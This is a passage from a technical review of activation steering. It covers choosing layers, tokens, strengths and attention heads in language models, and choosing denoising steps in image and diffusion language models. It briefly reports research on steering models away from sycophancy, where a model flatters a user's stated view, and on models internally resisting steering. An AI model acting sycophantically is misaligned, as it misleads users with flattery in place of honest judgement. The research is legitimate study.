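Some researchers use a general rule, such as steering in the middle third of the network or at a fixed relative depth. The narrow ranges Raj found within each model give this some support, as does the range of 0.48 to 0.74 that Wang and colleagues found for emotions. But that range barely overlaps with the range of 0.35 to 0.52 for three of Raj's four models. Steering at 60% depth would have missed every layer Raj chose, though only by about one layer in Qwen2.5. Vectors for naming capitals and for one-word answers work best near opposite ends of the network, so a general rule would also have to account for what the vector does.

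Others expect a rule to work if it uses measurements from the particular model and concept. The results for d' and alignment are the best evidence for this view, since both greatly reduced the search and usually kept most of the benefit. Their failures are harder to predict. LayerNavigator also did not raise the probability of the intended answer in 8 of the 36 cases that Nelwan and Wicaksono tested, all of them in Aya.

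The remaining view is that only testing can identify a good layer. This view fits Da Silva and colleagues' results best, because a rule that always selects a top layer can't show that a model doesn't respond to intervention at any layer. But a test's results are conclusive only for the strengths, prompts and measures it includes, as Raj's results for hallucination show.

In practice, the last two views are compatible, since even the shortcut with three layers and d' uses validation results to choose the final layer and strength. For behaviours like those in these studies, a sensible plan is to rank the layers by d' or alignment, try several strengths at the top three, and include a middle layer or two that the ranking left out. A full sweep is still necessary if none of these layers works, or if the result matters enough to justify the extra computation.

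## Choosing the number of layers, the tokens and the strength

After finding a promising layer, an experimenter still has to decide whether to steer other layers too, which tokens to steer, and how strongly. These choices interact, because a strength that works at one token can be far too high when applied to every token, and a vector that fails at one layer may work when applied at eight layers.

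### When one layer isn't enough

*Stories in Space* used a probe's weights to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards rating stories as happier. After an edit at layer 8 alone, probes detected extra happiness in only the next few layers, but steering layers 7 to 14 together changed the output.

The paper attributes the fading to "self-repair", meaning that later layers undo the change. But several different processes would look the same:

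- A later layer may write something that cancels the push, as happened to Jacopin's weaker edits.
- Attention may bring in the original information again from tokens that the edit left alone.
- The push may still be there, but later layers may represent happiness in a different direction, so their probes miss it.
- The push may stay the same size while the activations around it grow.

Steering several layers could help in all four cases, so its success doesn't identify the cause. A more direct check is to run the model with and without the edit and measure how much of the steering vector v remains at each later layer:

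remaining push = ((steered activation − unsteered activation) · v) / (v · v)

This equals the steering strength at the edited layer. If it drops to zero within the next few layers, something in them has cancelled the steering. If it stays high while the effect fades, later layers may not be using that direction.

The choice of vector also matters. In the same paper, a plain difference between means worked at a single layer. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that directions good for probing can be poor for steering, so it makes sense to try a different vector before adding more layers.

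In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether one layer's activations are enough to switch a model to a task. They gave Llama prompts with examples of English-to-Spanish translation, but shuffled the answers so the English and Spanish words no longer matched. Then they copied in the last token's activations from a run with correct examples. They did the same in Qwen with past tenses. Copying at one early layer gave less than 2% of the effect of copying at that layer and all later ones.

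Copying at every layer was bound to work, because the last token's activations at the last layer determine the answer. Still, the correct activations at the early layer weren't enough. Either the last token didn't yet hold the task there, or later layers overwrote it using the shuffled examples.

A function vector did work at the same layer. When Shih and colleagues added it there and subtracted it a few layers later, its task-specific effect disappeared. The effect survived only if they subtracted the vector late in the network. So the model hadn't quickly turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, and anything that cancelled the vector early would have removed its effect.

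Editing one layer can be enough if later layers read a value from the edited token. Shih and colleagues trained a model to write down the state of a simple system after each move. They then changed part of that state by editing the activations of a single token at layer 12, leaving the visible text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits.

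An effect can also fade over the course of an answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* studied models that sometimes drifted off topic under steering, then corrected themselves partway through. Internal features associated with self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in ordinary answers. They were still 2.1 times as active after the correction, so the steering may still have had some influence.

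### When more layers do damage

In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a 36-layer model write scientific abstracts in a particular author's style. Their steering vectors were the average activations for three of the author's abstracts minus the average for the model's own abstracts of the same papers. They then tested whether a classifier could pick out the right author from 203.

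| Layers steered | Style accuracy |
|---|---|
| 18–20 | 36.0% |
| 20–22 | 35.0% |
| All 36 | 2.5% |

The classifier also recognises topics, and it scored 31.0% on unsteered abstracts from a separate test set. The gain from steering only the narrow band is therefore small, but steering every layer clearly did serious damage.

Popp and colleagues suggest that the pushes accumulated. This is especially likely with differences between means, because the residual stream carries information forward. Suppose an author's style adds v to the stream at layer 18 and later layers leave it there. The measured difference will then be about v at layers 18, 19 and 20, so adding it at all three layers puts about 3v into the stream instead of the intended v. Each of Popp and colleagues' vectors was already about a third as long as the activations at these layers.

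All three conditions used the same strength per layer, so the result doesn't show that steering 36 layers is too many at every strength. With a network trained to produce the vectors, including their lengths, steering all 36 layers gave 35.0% accuracy on the test set, and steering only layers 18 to 20 gave 34.0%. Steering only those three layers produced better writing. A judge model preferred the resulting abstracts to the authors' own 97.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% when all layers were steered.

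The effect of steering more layers also varies in other results. *First-Order Steering* (2026) found that steering all layers instead of one raised the average score for following a target behaviour from 64.7% to 81.2% in Qwen and from 32.0% to 34.3% in Gemma, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in Mistral. With one of Nelwan and Wicaksono's methods for choosing layers, steering one layer turned 12 correct answers into wrong ones over 2,400 tests. Steering five layers turned 249 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected 228 wrong ones.

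A fairer comparison would divide a fixed total strength among the layers. For example, if a strength of 0.6 works at one layer, the comparison could start with 0.2 at each of three layers. This would help to show whether Wang and colleagues' four-layer edit for joy worked better because of where it acted or because its total strength was greater. The choice of layers also matters when strength is equal. Using three layers, Nelwan and Wicaksono got better results by choosing them for each input than by using a fixed set.

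The vectors at different layers may also conflict. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their sum has a length of 1.95. At a similarity of −0.5, the length is only 1, so the second vector adds disturbance without adding length. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) therefore steered only with features whose directions roughly agreed between layers. Ordinary difference vectors at the same layers made the text incoherent at most strengths.

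Their other tests are weaker evidence that agreement is essential. In Gemma, dropping the agreement requirement slightly increased the reduction in toxic text, from 0.075 to 0.088. In Llama, a single-layer version reduced sycophancy more than the full method did (0.193 against 0.128) and harmed fluency less. Sycophancy in Gemma was the only case where the full method worked and every simpler version failed.

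### Scaling the strength to the activations

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, report that activations in Gemma-2-2B have a length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. Suppose that someone adds a vector of length 15, at right angles to the activation, at each of these layers:

| | Layer 22 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation | 75 | 188 |
| Length of the added vector | 15 | 15 |
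| Relative strength | 20% | 8% |
| Change in the activation's direction | 11.3° | 4.6° |
| Added length needed for 20% | 15 | 37.6 |

The direction matters because each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. The same vector therefore changes the next layer's rescaled input much less when the activation is longer.

Khan and colleagues steered with features from sparse autoencoders and looked for the lowest strength at which each feature raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, 3% of features never reached that threshold at layer 20, compared with 46% at layer 36. If activations have larger norms at layer 36, the same strengths would be relatively weaker there, which would help explain the difference. But steering at layer 36 also leaves fewer later layers to respond to the change, and the features weren't the same at both layers.

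At layer 24 of the smaller model, steering made the text incoherent at most strengths. Khan and colleagues attribute this to longer activations, which they say made each push about 2.5 times as strong. That makes sense only if they multiplied each strength by the activation's length. Their equation doesn't include that step, and without it the push at layer 24 would be weaker relative to the activations. If they did multiply, the relative strengths were equal across layers, and steering was more disruptive at layer 24. Relative strength is a good starting point for a search, but each layer may still need its own range.

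A relative strength of 100% is usually far too high. In the vision-language model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations at layers 22 to 24 had lengths of 244 to 391, while the average difference between frightening and neutral scenes had a length of 33 to 59. A vector as long as the activation would therefore be about seven times as long as the natural difference. It helps to report the added vector's length relative to both, because the first ratio measures how much the edit disturbs the activation and the second measures how far it goes beyond ordinary examples.

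Interventions much stronger than the changes seen in ordinary examples sometimes work. Shih and colleagues' function vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and shrinking them to the natural size removed almost all of their effect. But at full length, three other structured vectors, including one for a different task, worked at least as well in Qwen. A random vector had a much weaker effect, so comparing only with random vectors would have made the function vector look more specific than it was.

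Increasing the strength can also weaken the intended effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that as strength increased, the intended concept became more prominent at later layers, but at earlier layers its prominence rose and then fell. A weak effect at an early layer could therefore mean that the strength is too high. Instruction following also got worse as strength increased for every method tested.

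### Which tokens to edit

The right strength depends on how many tokens receive the push, and which ones. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used these maximum strengths:

| Tokens steered | Gemma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |

A strength of 50 may work at the last prompt token, but it is ten times the paper's maximum for the whole prompt.

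Steering all tokens suits a general property, such as a cheerful tone, while changing one object requires editing its tokens or image patches. The last token is a good target only after the model has gathered the relevant information there.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. They gave vision-language models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and copied in activations from a run on a picture of a normal yellow one. For each model, they chose a layer near the point where the logit lens began to favour the colour in the picture.

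Replacing the last token's activations changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in only 0 to 1% of cases. Replacing the whole sequence did so in 60 to 84%. Image tokens accounted for nearly all of this effect in most models, and replacing only the text tokens' activations changed at most 2% of answers.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that last-token patching doesn't work for vision-language models, but they tested it at only one layer per model, which was layer 18 in Qwen2-VL-7B. Assouel and colleagues found that the last token of the same model gets features from the image mainly at layers 21 to 27. After a last-token edit at layer 18, the model could still take in "blue" from the image, so a later edit might have worked. Replacing all the image tokens is close to showing the model a different picture from that layer onwards.

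They also tried steering towards the colours in the pictures. Steering only the last token had no effect. Steering every token at layer 3 of InternVL2 raised accuracy from 83.6% to 87.0%, correcting 16 answers and making 6 correct ones wrong. Steering at layers 19 and 26 had almost no effect. This gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers seem to have chosen the best layer using the same pictures.

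Steering more tokens isn't always better. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, in a fixed context, changing a single token can reproduce a longer prompt's effect on the output of attention. Spreading the same change over more tokens doesn't necessarily keep the match closer when the input changes.

The token used to build the vector also matters. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) could steer 49.3% of its concepts with vectors from one fixed token near the end of the prompt. This rose to 78.2% when the vectors came from the token at each layer that attended most to the part of the prompt describing the concept.

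### Steering attention heads

An experimenter can steer a few of a layer's attention heads instead of the whole layer. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose heads for properties that show up across a long answer, such as writing in verse.

They start with pairs of prompts, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and record the model's answer to each. Then they run the prose prompt again, replace one head's output with its output from the verse prompt, and calculate

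score = log p(verse answer) − log p(prose answer)

A high score means the head makes the whole verse answer more likely relative to the prose one. They repeat this for every head, average over 50 pairs, and steer the heads with the highest scores. A faster version, which estimates all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, worked about as well.

For sycophancy, the paired prompts ask for criticism of a haiku that the user claims to love or hate. The aim is to get the more critical answer even when the user loves the poem. A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it showed the intended property and was also relevant and fluent. The table gives average success over 120 combinations of strength and number of heads, using difference-in-means vectors:

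| Task | Model | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probe | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | Qwen-14B | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| Verse | OLMo-13B | 34% | 12% | 11% |
| Verse | SOLAR-10.7B | 46% | 15% | 13% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen-14B | 78% | 66% | 64% |
| Sycophancy | OLMo-13B | 70% | 64% | 53% |
| Sycophancy | SOLAR-10.7B | 79% | 71% | 60% |

When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues added a difference to the heads' outputs, patching found better heads than probing in all six cases. When they overwrote the outputs with an average instead, probing found better heads for verse in Qwen and SOLAR.

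These averages also include many settings that nobody would use. The detailed results for verse in Qwen show that choosing heads carefully wasn't necessary at all:

| Strength | Top 10% of heads | Top 50% of heads | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 46% | 94% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 70% | 84% | 4% |
| 10 | 34% | 2% | 4% |

Steering every head worked perfectly at a strength of 2 and almost never at 5, while steering only the top 10% of heads needed a much higher strength. Someone who compared the two only at a strength of 5 would have concluded that steering every head doesn't work.

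Success on the original prompts also didn't guarantee success on new kinds of prompts, where the best settings worked 20 to 80% of the time for verse but only 10 to 30% for sycophancy. The sycophancy vectors may have represented the difference between "love" and "hate" more than a general willingness to criticise.

Neither task tests binding. A test of binding would need paired prompts that contain the same colours and shapes in different combinations. Otherwise, the highest-scoring heads might only carry the word "red".

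### What to try when an edit fails

Measuring the remaining push and changing a few settings can narrow down why an edit failed. The results are easier to interpret if only one setting changes at a time.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next tests |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the output, although the push remains in later layers | Later layers don't use this direction, the edit is at the wrong token, or the push is too weak | Replace probe weights with a difference between means; edit the tokens that hold the information; raise the relative strength |
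| No effect from an edit near the last layer | Too few layers remain to act on it | Use the same relative strength at an earlier layer |
| An effect that fades after a few layers | Later layers cancel the push, or attention brings back the original information | Measure the remaining push; edit the source tokens as well; divide the total strength among several neighbouring layers |
| An effect that fades during the answer | The edit covers only the prompt, or the model corrects itself | Steer the output tokens too; compare the start and end of each answer |
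| Incoherent text | The push is too strong, or pushes at several layers or tokens add up | Halve the strength; go back to one layer or fewer tokens; check the relative strength at each layer |
| Unrelated vectors of the same length work equally well | The effect comes from a large disturbance more than from the concept | Lower the strength; compare with vectors for other tasks as well as random ones |

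## Choosing the denoising step in diffusion models

Noise hides small differences between images before it hides large ones. As you add noise to a photo of an old woman wearing glasses on a beach, the glasses disappear first. Then you can no longer tell how old she is, and eventually only the rough division into sand, sea and sky is left. A diffusion model works in the opposite direction. Early in denoising, the image is too noisy to hold much more than a rough layout, so the layout settles first, then the content, then the fine detail. An experimenter therefore has some idea of this order before running any tests.

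### Critical windows

A feature of an image can settle during a short part of the denoising process. Li and Chen (2024, *Critical windows*) call this part a critical window, and study it by adding noise to a finished image and then denoising it again. If they add a little noise to a picture of a brown cat, the model returns nearly the same picture. With more noise, it produces a cat of another colour. With a lot of noise, it produces a new image that may not contain a cat.

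A toy example shows why the change can be sudden. Suppose that each image is a single number, and that the numbers form two equally common clusters centred on −100 and +100, each with a standard deviation of 1. Adding noise for a time t shrinks every number by a factor of e^(−t) and adds just enough randomness to keep each cluster's spread at 1. The centres are then at −m and +m, where

m = 100 × e^(−t)

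An ideal denoiser that starts from a noisy number y ends in the positive cluster with probability

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2my))

The table shows how often a number that started in one cluster returns to it. The third column shows this for clusters that start at −10 and +10.

| Distance m of each centre from zero | Noise time t, clusters at ±100 | Noise time t, clusters at ±10 | Returns to the same cluster |
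|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 97% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 53% |

Generation proceeds from the bottom of this table to the top, as noise decreases. For the distant clusters, the rate rises from 60% to 97% as t falls from 5.3 to 3.9, so most of the choice happens in that window. For the closer clusters, the window is equally long but comes later, between t = 3.0 and t = 1.6. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) proves that this pattern holds in any number of dimensions. The window lies around the logarithm of half the distance between the centres, and its width depends only on how strict the cut-off is.

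Li and Chen extend the idea to clusters within clusters. If cats differ from other subjects more than brown cats differ from black ones, the model settles on a cat first and on its colour later. Their proof assumes well-separated groups and a perfect denoiser. Concepts that vary continuously, such as age, may not form such groups.

### Intervening inside and outside a window

If a choice happens in a window, guiding the model only during that window should be enough. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested this with DiT-XL, which generates an image of a requested class. When the model received the class "golden retriever" only between times 0.2 and 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, it produced a recognisable dog. When it received the class only outside that window, the result was much worse, although textures could still look plausible.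 Both conditions covered half the scale, so duration doesn't explain the difference.

Half the process is still a wide window, but a finer test supplied the class for only a tenth of it at a time. The images had the fewest classification errors when that tenth began at about 0.4.

Sakamoto and Sakamoto (2026), in *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, looked for a window using the model's own behaviour. If u(x) is the direction in which the model is about to change an image x, scaled to length 1, they nudge the image by a small amount h in a random direction z and calculate

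instability = ‖u(x + hz) − u(x − hz)‖ / 2h

In the toy example, this would be highest near zero, where a small nudge changes which cluster the denoiser heads for.

They used this measure to choose when to guide a small image generator towards aeroplanes. A classifier supplied the guidance by pushing the image towards the right class at each chosen step. They generated 25 images in each condition:

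| Guided steps, out of 250 | Share of images classified as aeroplanes |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| All 250 | 100% |
| 10 steps in the predicted window | 96% |
| 11 steps in another window | 4% |

*How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that two windows of equal width can contain different numbers of steps, so one may deliver more guidance. Here the unsuccessful window contained one more step than the successful one, so extra steps don't explain the success.

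The location of the successful window is surprising, though. It covers times 30 to 70, and the other window covers 180 to 220. Models of this kind usually number time from about 1,000 for pure noise down to 0 for the clean image, which would put the successful window near the end of denoising. Perhaps the subject of such tiny pictures isn't settled until late, or perhaps late guidance led a classifier to label images as aeroplanes even though they weren't convincing. The experiment tried only one other window, so it doesn't show that guidance would fail everywhere else.

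### Switching the prompt at every step

Sammani and colleagues' method, Prompt-Conditioned Intervention, locates commitment without any access to the model's activations. To test the concept "old", for example, they switched from a base prompt for a person to one for an old person at each step in turn, using 100 different starting noises. A vision-language model then looked at each finished image and answered a question such as whether the person was old. The result is an insertion-success curve:

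C(τ) = share of images that show the concept after a switch at time τ

Some base prompts produce the concept without a switch. Sammani and colleagues therefore discarded starting noises from which the base prompt already produced an old person. If too few noises remained, they also steered the base image away from the concept.

They tested about 800 concept descriptions, made by placing each concept in eight contexts, on five generators: Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. The order was broadly the same in all five:

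- Style, time of day, weather, season and colour needed the earliest switch.
- Age and gender could wait until around the middle.
- Accessories could wait the longest among the human features, until the middle or somewhat later.

This is roughly what the theory predicts, since turning day into night changes the whole image and adding glasses changes a small part. Colour is a partial exception. Sammani and colleagues class it as a property of the whole scene, but their question was about the colour of a table. Someone who wants to recolour a single object may therefore have to change the prompt early.

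In general, the prompt also had to mention a concept earlier when it was more unusual for the scene. Hospital scrubs needed an earlier switch on a street than in a hospital, as did animals in a living room compared with the countryside. The model could add a baby later to a playground than to a bus stop, but the order was reversed for a teenager. Presumably, the model has less to change if the image is already developing into a scene that suits the concept.

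Adding two concepts at once usually gave almost the same curves as adding each alone. But when the new prompt included both a woman and a sketch, each could be added at a later denoising step than it could alone.

When Sammani and colleagues started with a concept in the prompt and then took it out, removal stopped working considerably earlier than insertion had. You therefore can't use a curve for adding glasses to determine when it becomes too late to remove them.

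Switching the prompt late can also have a partial effect. Sakamoto and Sakamoto started an image in Stable Diffusion 3.5 as a golden retriever in a meadow and switched to a volcanic eruption at the point where they estimated the model had committed. The image remained a dog but gained lava-like elements. When they reversed the prompts, the image remained a volcano but gained dog-like features. The first case could count as a success if it is scored by whether the image contains lava, but not if it is scored by the main subject.

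### Reading a step from the curve

Sammani and colleagues set τ = 1 for pure noise and τ = 0 for the finished image, so a larger τ means an earlier switch. They define τ50 as the smallest τ (the latest switch) at which the concept appears at least half of the time. τ70 is the same measure with a 70% threshold.

For accessories in Stable Diffusion 2.1, τ50 is 0.46 and τ70 is 0.58. The model takes 50 steps, so the number completed before the switch is

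k = 50 × (1 − τ)

This gives k = 21 for τ70 and k = 27 for τ50. Switching after 21 steps makes glasses appear about 70% of the time, and switching after 27 lowers that to about 50%. Reading the axis backwards would give 50 × 0.58 = 29 steps for τ70, which is later than even the 50% point. These are averages over many accessories and contexts, so a particular pair of glasses may need a different step.

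The formula assumes that τ falls by the same amount at each step, which isn't true of every generator. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 for 30 steps in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, and the time was still 0.76 after 15 of them. Looking up the time of each step in the generator's own schedule is safer. Comparisons between models are also less certain, because the same τ may not correspond to the same share of the steps. This affects Sammani and colleagues' report that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX commit earlier than the older generators.

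Switching early is more likely to insert the concept but also changes more of the original image. Sammani and colleagues measured this trade-off on 1,760 edited images, comparing switches at different points on the curve with two existing editing methods. All three scores come from CLIP, a model that measures how closely images and texts match, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Similarity to the original image | Match with the new prompt | Change in the intended direction |
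|---|---|---|---|
| NTI+P2P | 0.867 | 0.222 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.063 |
| Switch at τ30 | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| Switch at τ50 | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| Switch at τ60 | 0.863 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
| Switch at τ70 | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
| Switch at τ90 | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

They recommend switching at a step between τ50 and τ70 and say that their method beats both others on every measure, but in this table only τ50 does. The first column is also a rough measure of preservation, because making someone look old lowers the similarity even if nothing else changes. An editor who mainly wants to preserve the original picture could start at τ50 and move earlier only if the concept fails to appear.

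A full curve also takes a lot of compute. With 50 possible switch steps and 100 starting noises, one concept in one context requires 5,000 finished images. Testing fewer steps gives a rougher curve that may be good enough for choosing a step.

### Steering activations at different steps

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of the denoising process in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used the resulting features to edit activations in one block of layers in the middle of the network.

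In one experiment, they tried to move an object, such as a dog or a book, into a chosen quarter of the image by strengthening its features there and suppressing them everywhere else. In another, they pushed the whole image towards a style such as "cartoon" or "painting". They counted a style edit as a success if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the target, even slightly.

| Stage (1 is pure noise, 0 is clean) | Object in the chosen quarter | Image closer to the target style | Overall change caused by the style edit |
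|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 1.0–0.6 | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle, 0.6–0.2 | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final, 0.2–0 | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Moving an object to a chosen quarter of the image worked well only in the early stage, given that chance is 25%. Style edits worked best in the middle stage. Early style edits tended to rearrange the picture without giving it the intended style. The 78% for the final stage is flattering because it counts even tiny improvements. The average gain in similarity in that stage was less than a third of the gain in the middle stage, and Tinaz and colleagues saw only minor changes in texture.

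The evidence about layout is less clear than it looks from the percentages, because some of the drop from 80% to 35% could come from weaker steering. The strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the final stage. The features also differed between stages, so these settings aren't on exactly the same scale.

As with layers, the denoising step at which a concept is easiest to read can be a poor one for changing it. Tinaz and colleagues used activations from the first step to predict roughly where objects would appear in the finished image. At that step, the predicted outlines had an overlap score of about 0.26 with the actual objects. The predictions improved until about the middle of denoising and then levelled off, but by then attempts to move objects mostly failed.

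### Why prompts and activations can disagree

Sammani and colleagues found that prompts have to specify style early, while Tinaz and colleagues steered style best in the middle. One reason for this apparent conflict is that the two interventions cover different steps. Tinaz and colleagues' edits stopped at the end of each stage, but a new prompt stays in place until denoising ends, so an early switch also covers the middle. An insertion-success curve therefore gives the latest time to start, not the most effective step.

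The interventions also act on different parts of the computation. After a prompt switch, the model computes the changes from the new text and the image so far. An activation edit changes chosen features directly, regardless of the prompt. It may therefore work at later steps, when a prompt switch no longer does, or it may fail because later layers or steps undo it. The two studies used different models, styles and definitions of success, so they can't show how much each difference matters.

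Experimenters could get a clearer answer by varying the start and end of the same edit separately. Suppose a concept forms only during steps 10 to 14, and an edit must cover all five steps to work. An edit that continues to the last denoising step will then work only if it starts by step 10, and one that begins at the first step will work only if it lasts through step 14. Varying the start therefore shows when the concept begins to form, and varying the end shows when it finishes forming.

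### Objects that go missing

Image generators sometimes leave out an object named in the prompt, which is a separate failure from putting an attribute on the wrong object. Baek and colleagues studied omitted objects in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose layers process text and image tokens together. A text token such as "car" can therefore pick up information about whether the image being generated contains a car.

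Probes trained at the object's token predicted whether the object would appear in the finished image. They were most accurate at intermediate steps, where the best attention head reached 91%. At early steps, almost nothing was visible in the model's current estimate of the image, so the object seemed missing even from images that would later contain it. The object's presence or absence in that estimate matched the final image in only 41% of cases at early steps, compared with 97% at intermediate steps.

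To fix omissions, Baek and colleagues calculated a direction from "object present" to "object missing" and added it at the object's token. Although this strengthened the signal for a missing object, it made the model draw the object more often. Steering in the opposite direction made more objects disappear.

For prompts with two objects, they started at the first of 30 steps and varied when to stop:

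| Steps steered | None | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with both objects | 82% | 88% | 91% | 92% | 92% | 92% | 91% |

More than half of the gain came from steering the first five steps, even though the probes detected omissions best at intermediate steps. But Baek and colleagues steered the first five steps in every version, so the results don't show whether early steering is necessary or whether steering only the intermediate steps would work just as well.

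The direction clearly matters, although part of the improvement doesn't depend on it. In FLUX, steering raised accuracy on prompts with six objects from 18% to 40%, but random directions of the same kind raised it to 30%. Baek and colleagues ran a better test on 100 images with a missing object. Steering the missing object's token restored the object in 70% of the images, compared with 14% when they steered the tokens for objects already there. The method can also overcorrect and add extra copies of an object.

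### Diffusion language models

The idea of a critical window also applies to language models that fill in hidden tokens over many steps. Li, Karan and Chen give an example with two equally likely texts that differ at d positions. If each token is hidden with probability t, the chance that at least one of the differences is visible is

1 − t^d

When 90% of the tokens are hidden at random, the chance that at least one visible token distinguishes two texts is 10% if they differ at one position, 65% if they differ at ten and over 99.9% if they differ at 100. A choice that affects many words therefore settles earlier in denoising than one that affects only a few. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that discrete diffusion models go through the same phases as those that use continuous noise.

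Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, measured when topic, sentiment and style form in four diffusion language models by tracking sparse autoencoder features as the models generated text. In MDLM, a small model, topic features reached half of their growth after 2% of the steps and sentiment features after 23%. That fits the example if topic affects more words than sentiment does. But in DREAM, all three attributes formed in the last quarter of the process. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because DREAM began as an ordinary language model.

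They chose the layers first and then calculated a schedule of steps for each layer and attribute. Their "adaptive" schedule makes the push at each stage proportional to how much the features normally grow there:

weight = growth in this stage / growth in the fastest stage

For example, if 60%, 30%, 10% and 0% of the growth happens in four successive stages, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0. A steering strength of 10 then becomes 10, 5, 1.7 and 0.

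In theory, varying the push in this way can achieve the same effect with less damage. Suppose that damage grows with the square of the push, and that a push is three times as effective at one step as at another. To get a total effect of 10, a uniform schedule needs a push of 2.5 at both steps, since 3 × 2.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 10. The average damage per step is (2.5² + 2.5²) / 2 = 6.25. Pushes of 3 and 1 give the same effect, since 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, but the average damage is only (3² + 1²) / 2 = 5. Zhou and colleagues don't know how effective a push is at each step, so they use the growth of the features as a stand-in. This assumes that steering an attribute works best at the steps where it normally forms.

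They compared this schedule with steering uniformly at every step and with a "windowed" schedule, which uses full strength within an interval and none outside it. The table averages over topic, sentiment and style. Each cell gives a classifier's confidence that the text has the intended attribute, followed by a fluency score from 1 to 5.

| Model | No steering | Uniform | Windowed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
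| MDLM | 34%, 2.32 | 90%, 2.06 | 90%, 2.07 | 89%, 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33%, 2.23 | 98%, 2.00 | 97%, 2.10 | 89%, 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 35%, 3.56 | 95%, 2.56 | 92%, 2.64 | 85%, 2.97 |
| DREAM | 31%, 3.75 | 99.5%, 2.05 | 99%, 2.08 | 99%, 2.21 |

The adaptive schedule gave the most fluent text in every model, but in SEDD and LLaDA it also gave noticeably less control. It never applies a stronger intervention than the uniform schedule at the same strength setting, so it should do less damage at that setting. Comparing the schedules at equal control is more informative, and there the adaptive schedule gave better text than the uniform one in 82% of cases and than the windowed one in 72%. At equal quality, it gave more control in slightly under half of cases, so its main benefit seems to be less damage to the text.

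The adaptive schedule also makes the strength easier to choose. When Zhou and colleagues used one strength for every combination of attributes, control fell by an average of at most 1.2 percentage points with the adaptive schedule and by up to 9.2 points with the uniform one. But when they steered several attributes at once in DREAM, the adaptive schedule gave the least fluent text of the three. All the attributes in DREAM form within the same short period, which leaves less room for choosing different steps.

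### Are steps a firmer guide than layers?

In image generators, the order in which concepts form is more predictable across denoising steps than across layers. Adding noise removes fine differences before coarse ones, whatever network does the denoising, and the five generators that Sammani and colleagues tested followed the same broad order. No similar constraint makes a network handle layout in its early layers and accessories in its later ones. An editor can reasonably try early steps first for layout and somewhat later ones for accessories.

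The rule doesn't give an exact step, because the right step depends on the model, its schedule, the context and the type of edit, as the results for style show. The rule is even less reliable for diffusion language models, since MDLM and DREAM form the same attributes at opposite ends of the denoising process.

A step 20% of the way through generation does not correspond to a layer at a relative depth of 0.2. A vector added at the last layer of an early step can still affect all the later steps, because it changes the image they take as input. In a single pass, no layers would be left to use it. But the next step runs all its layers again on the prompt and the updated image, so it can undo an edit that changed the image only slightly.

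The best layer may also change from step to step. Tinaz and colleagues steered the same block throughout, and Zhou and colleagues fixed the layers before choosing the steps, so neither study searched every combination of layer and step. It takes less compute than a full search to find a promising range of steps first, compare a few layers within it, and then check whether moving the edit slightly earlier or later changes which layer works best.

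## Checking that the change reached the right object

A steering vector for "blue" may turn every object blue, because it encodes the colour but not which object it belongs to. Anyone who asks only about the square will count the edit as a success, even if the circle also changed.

### Echo vectors

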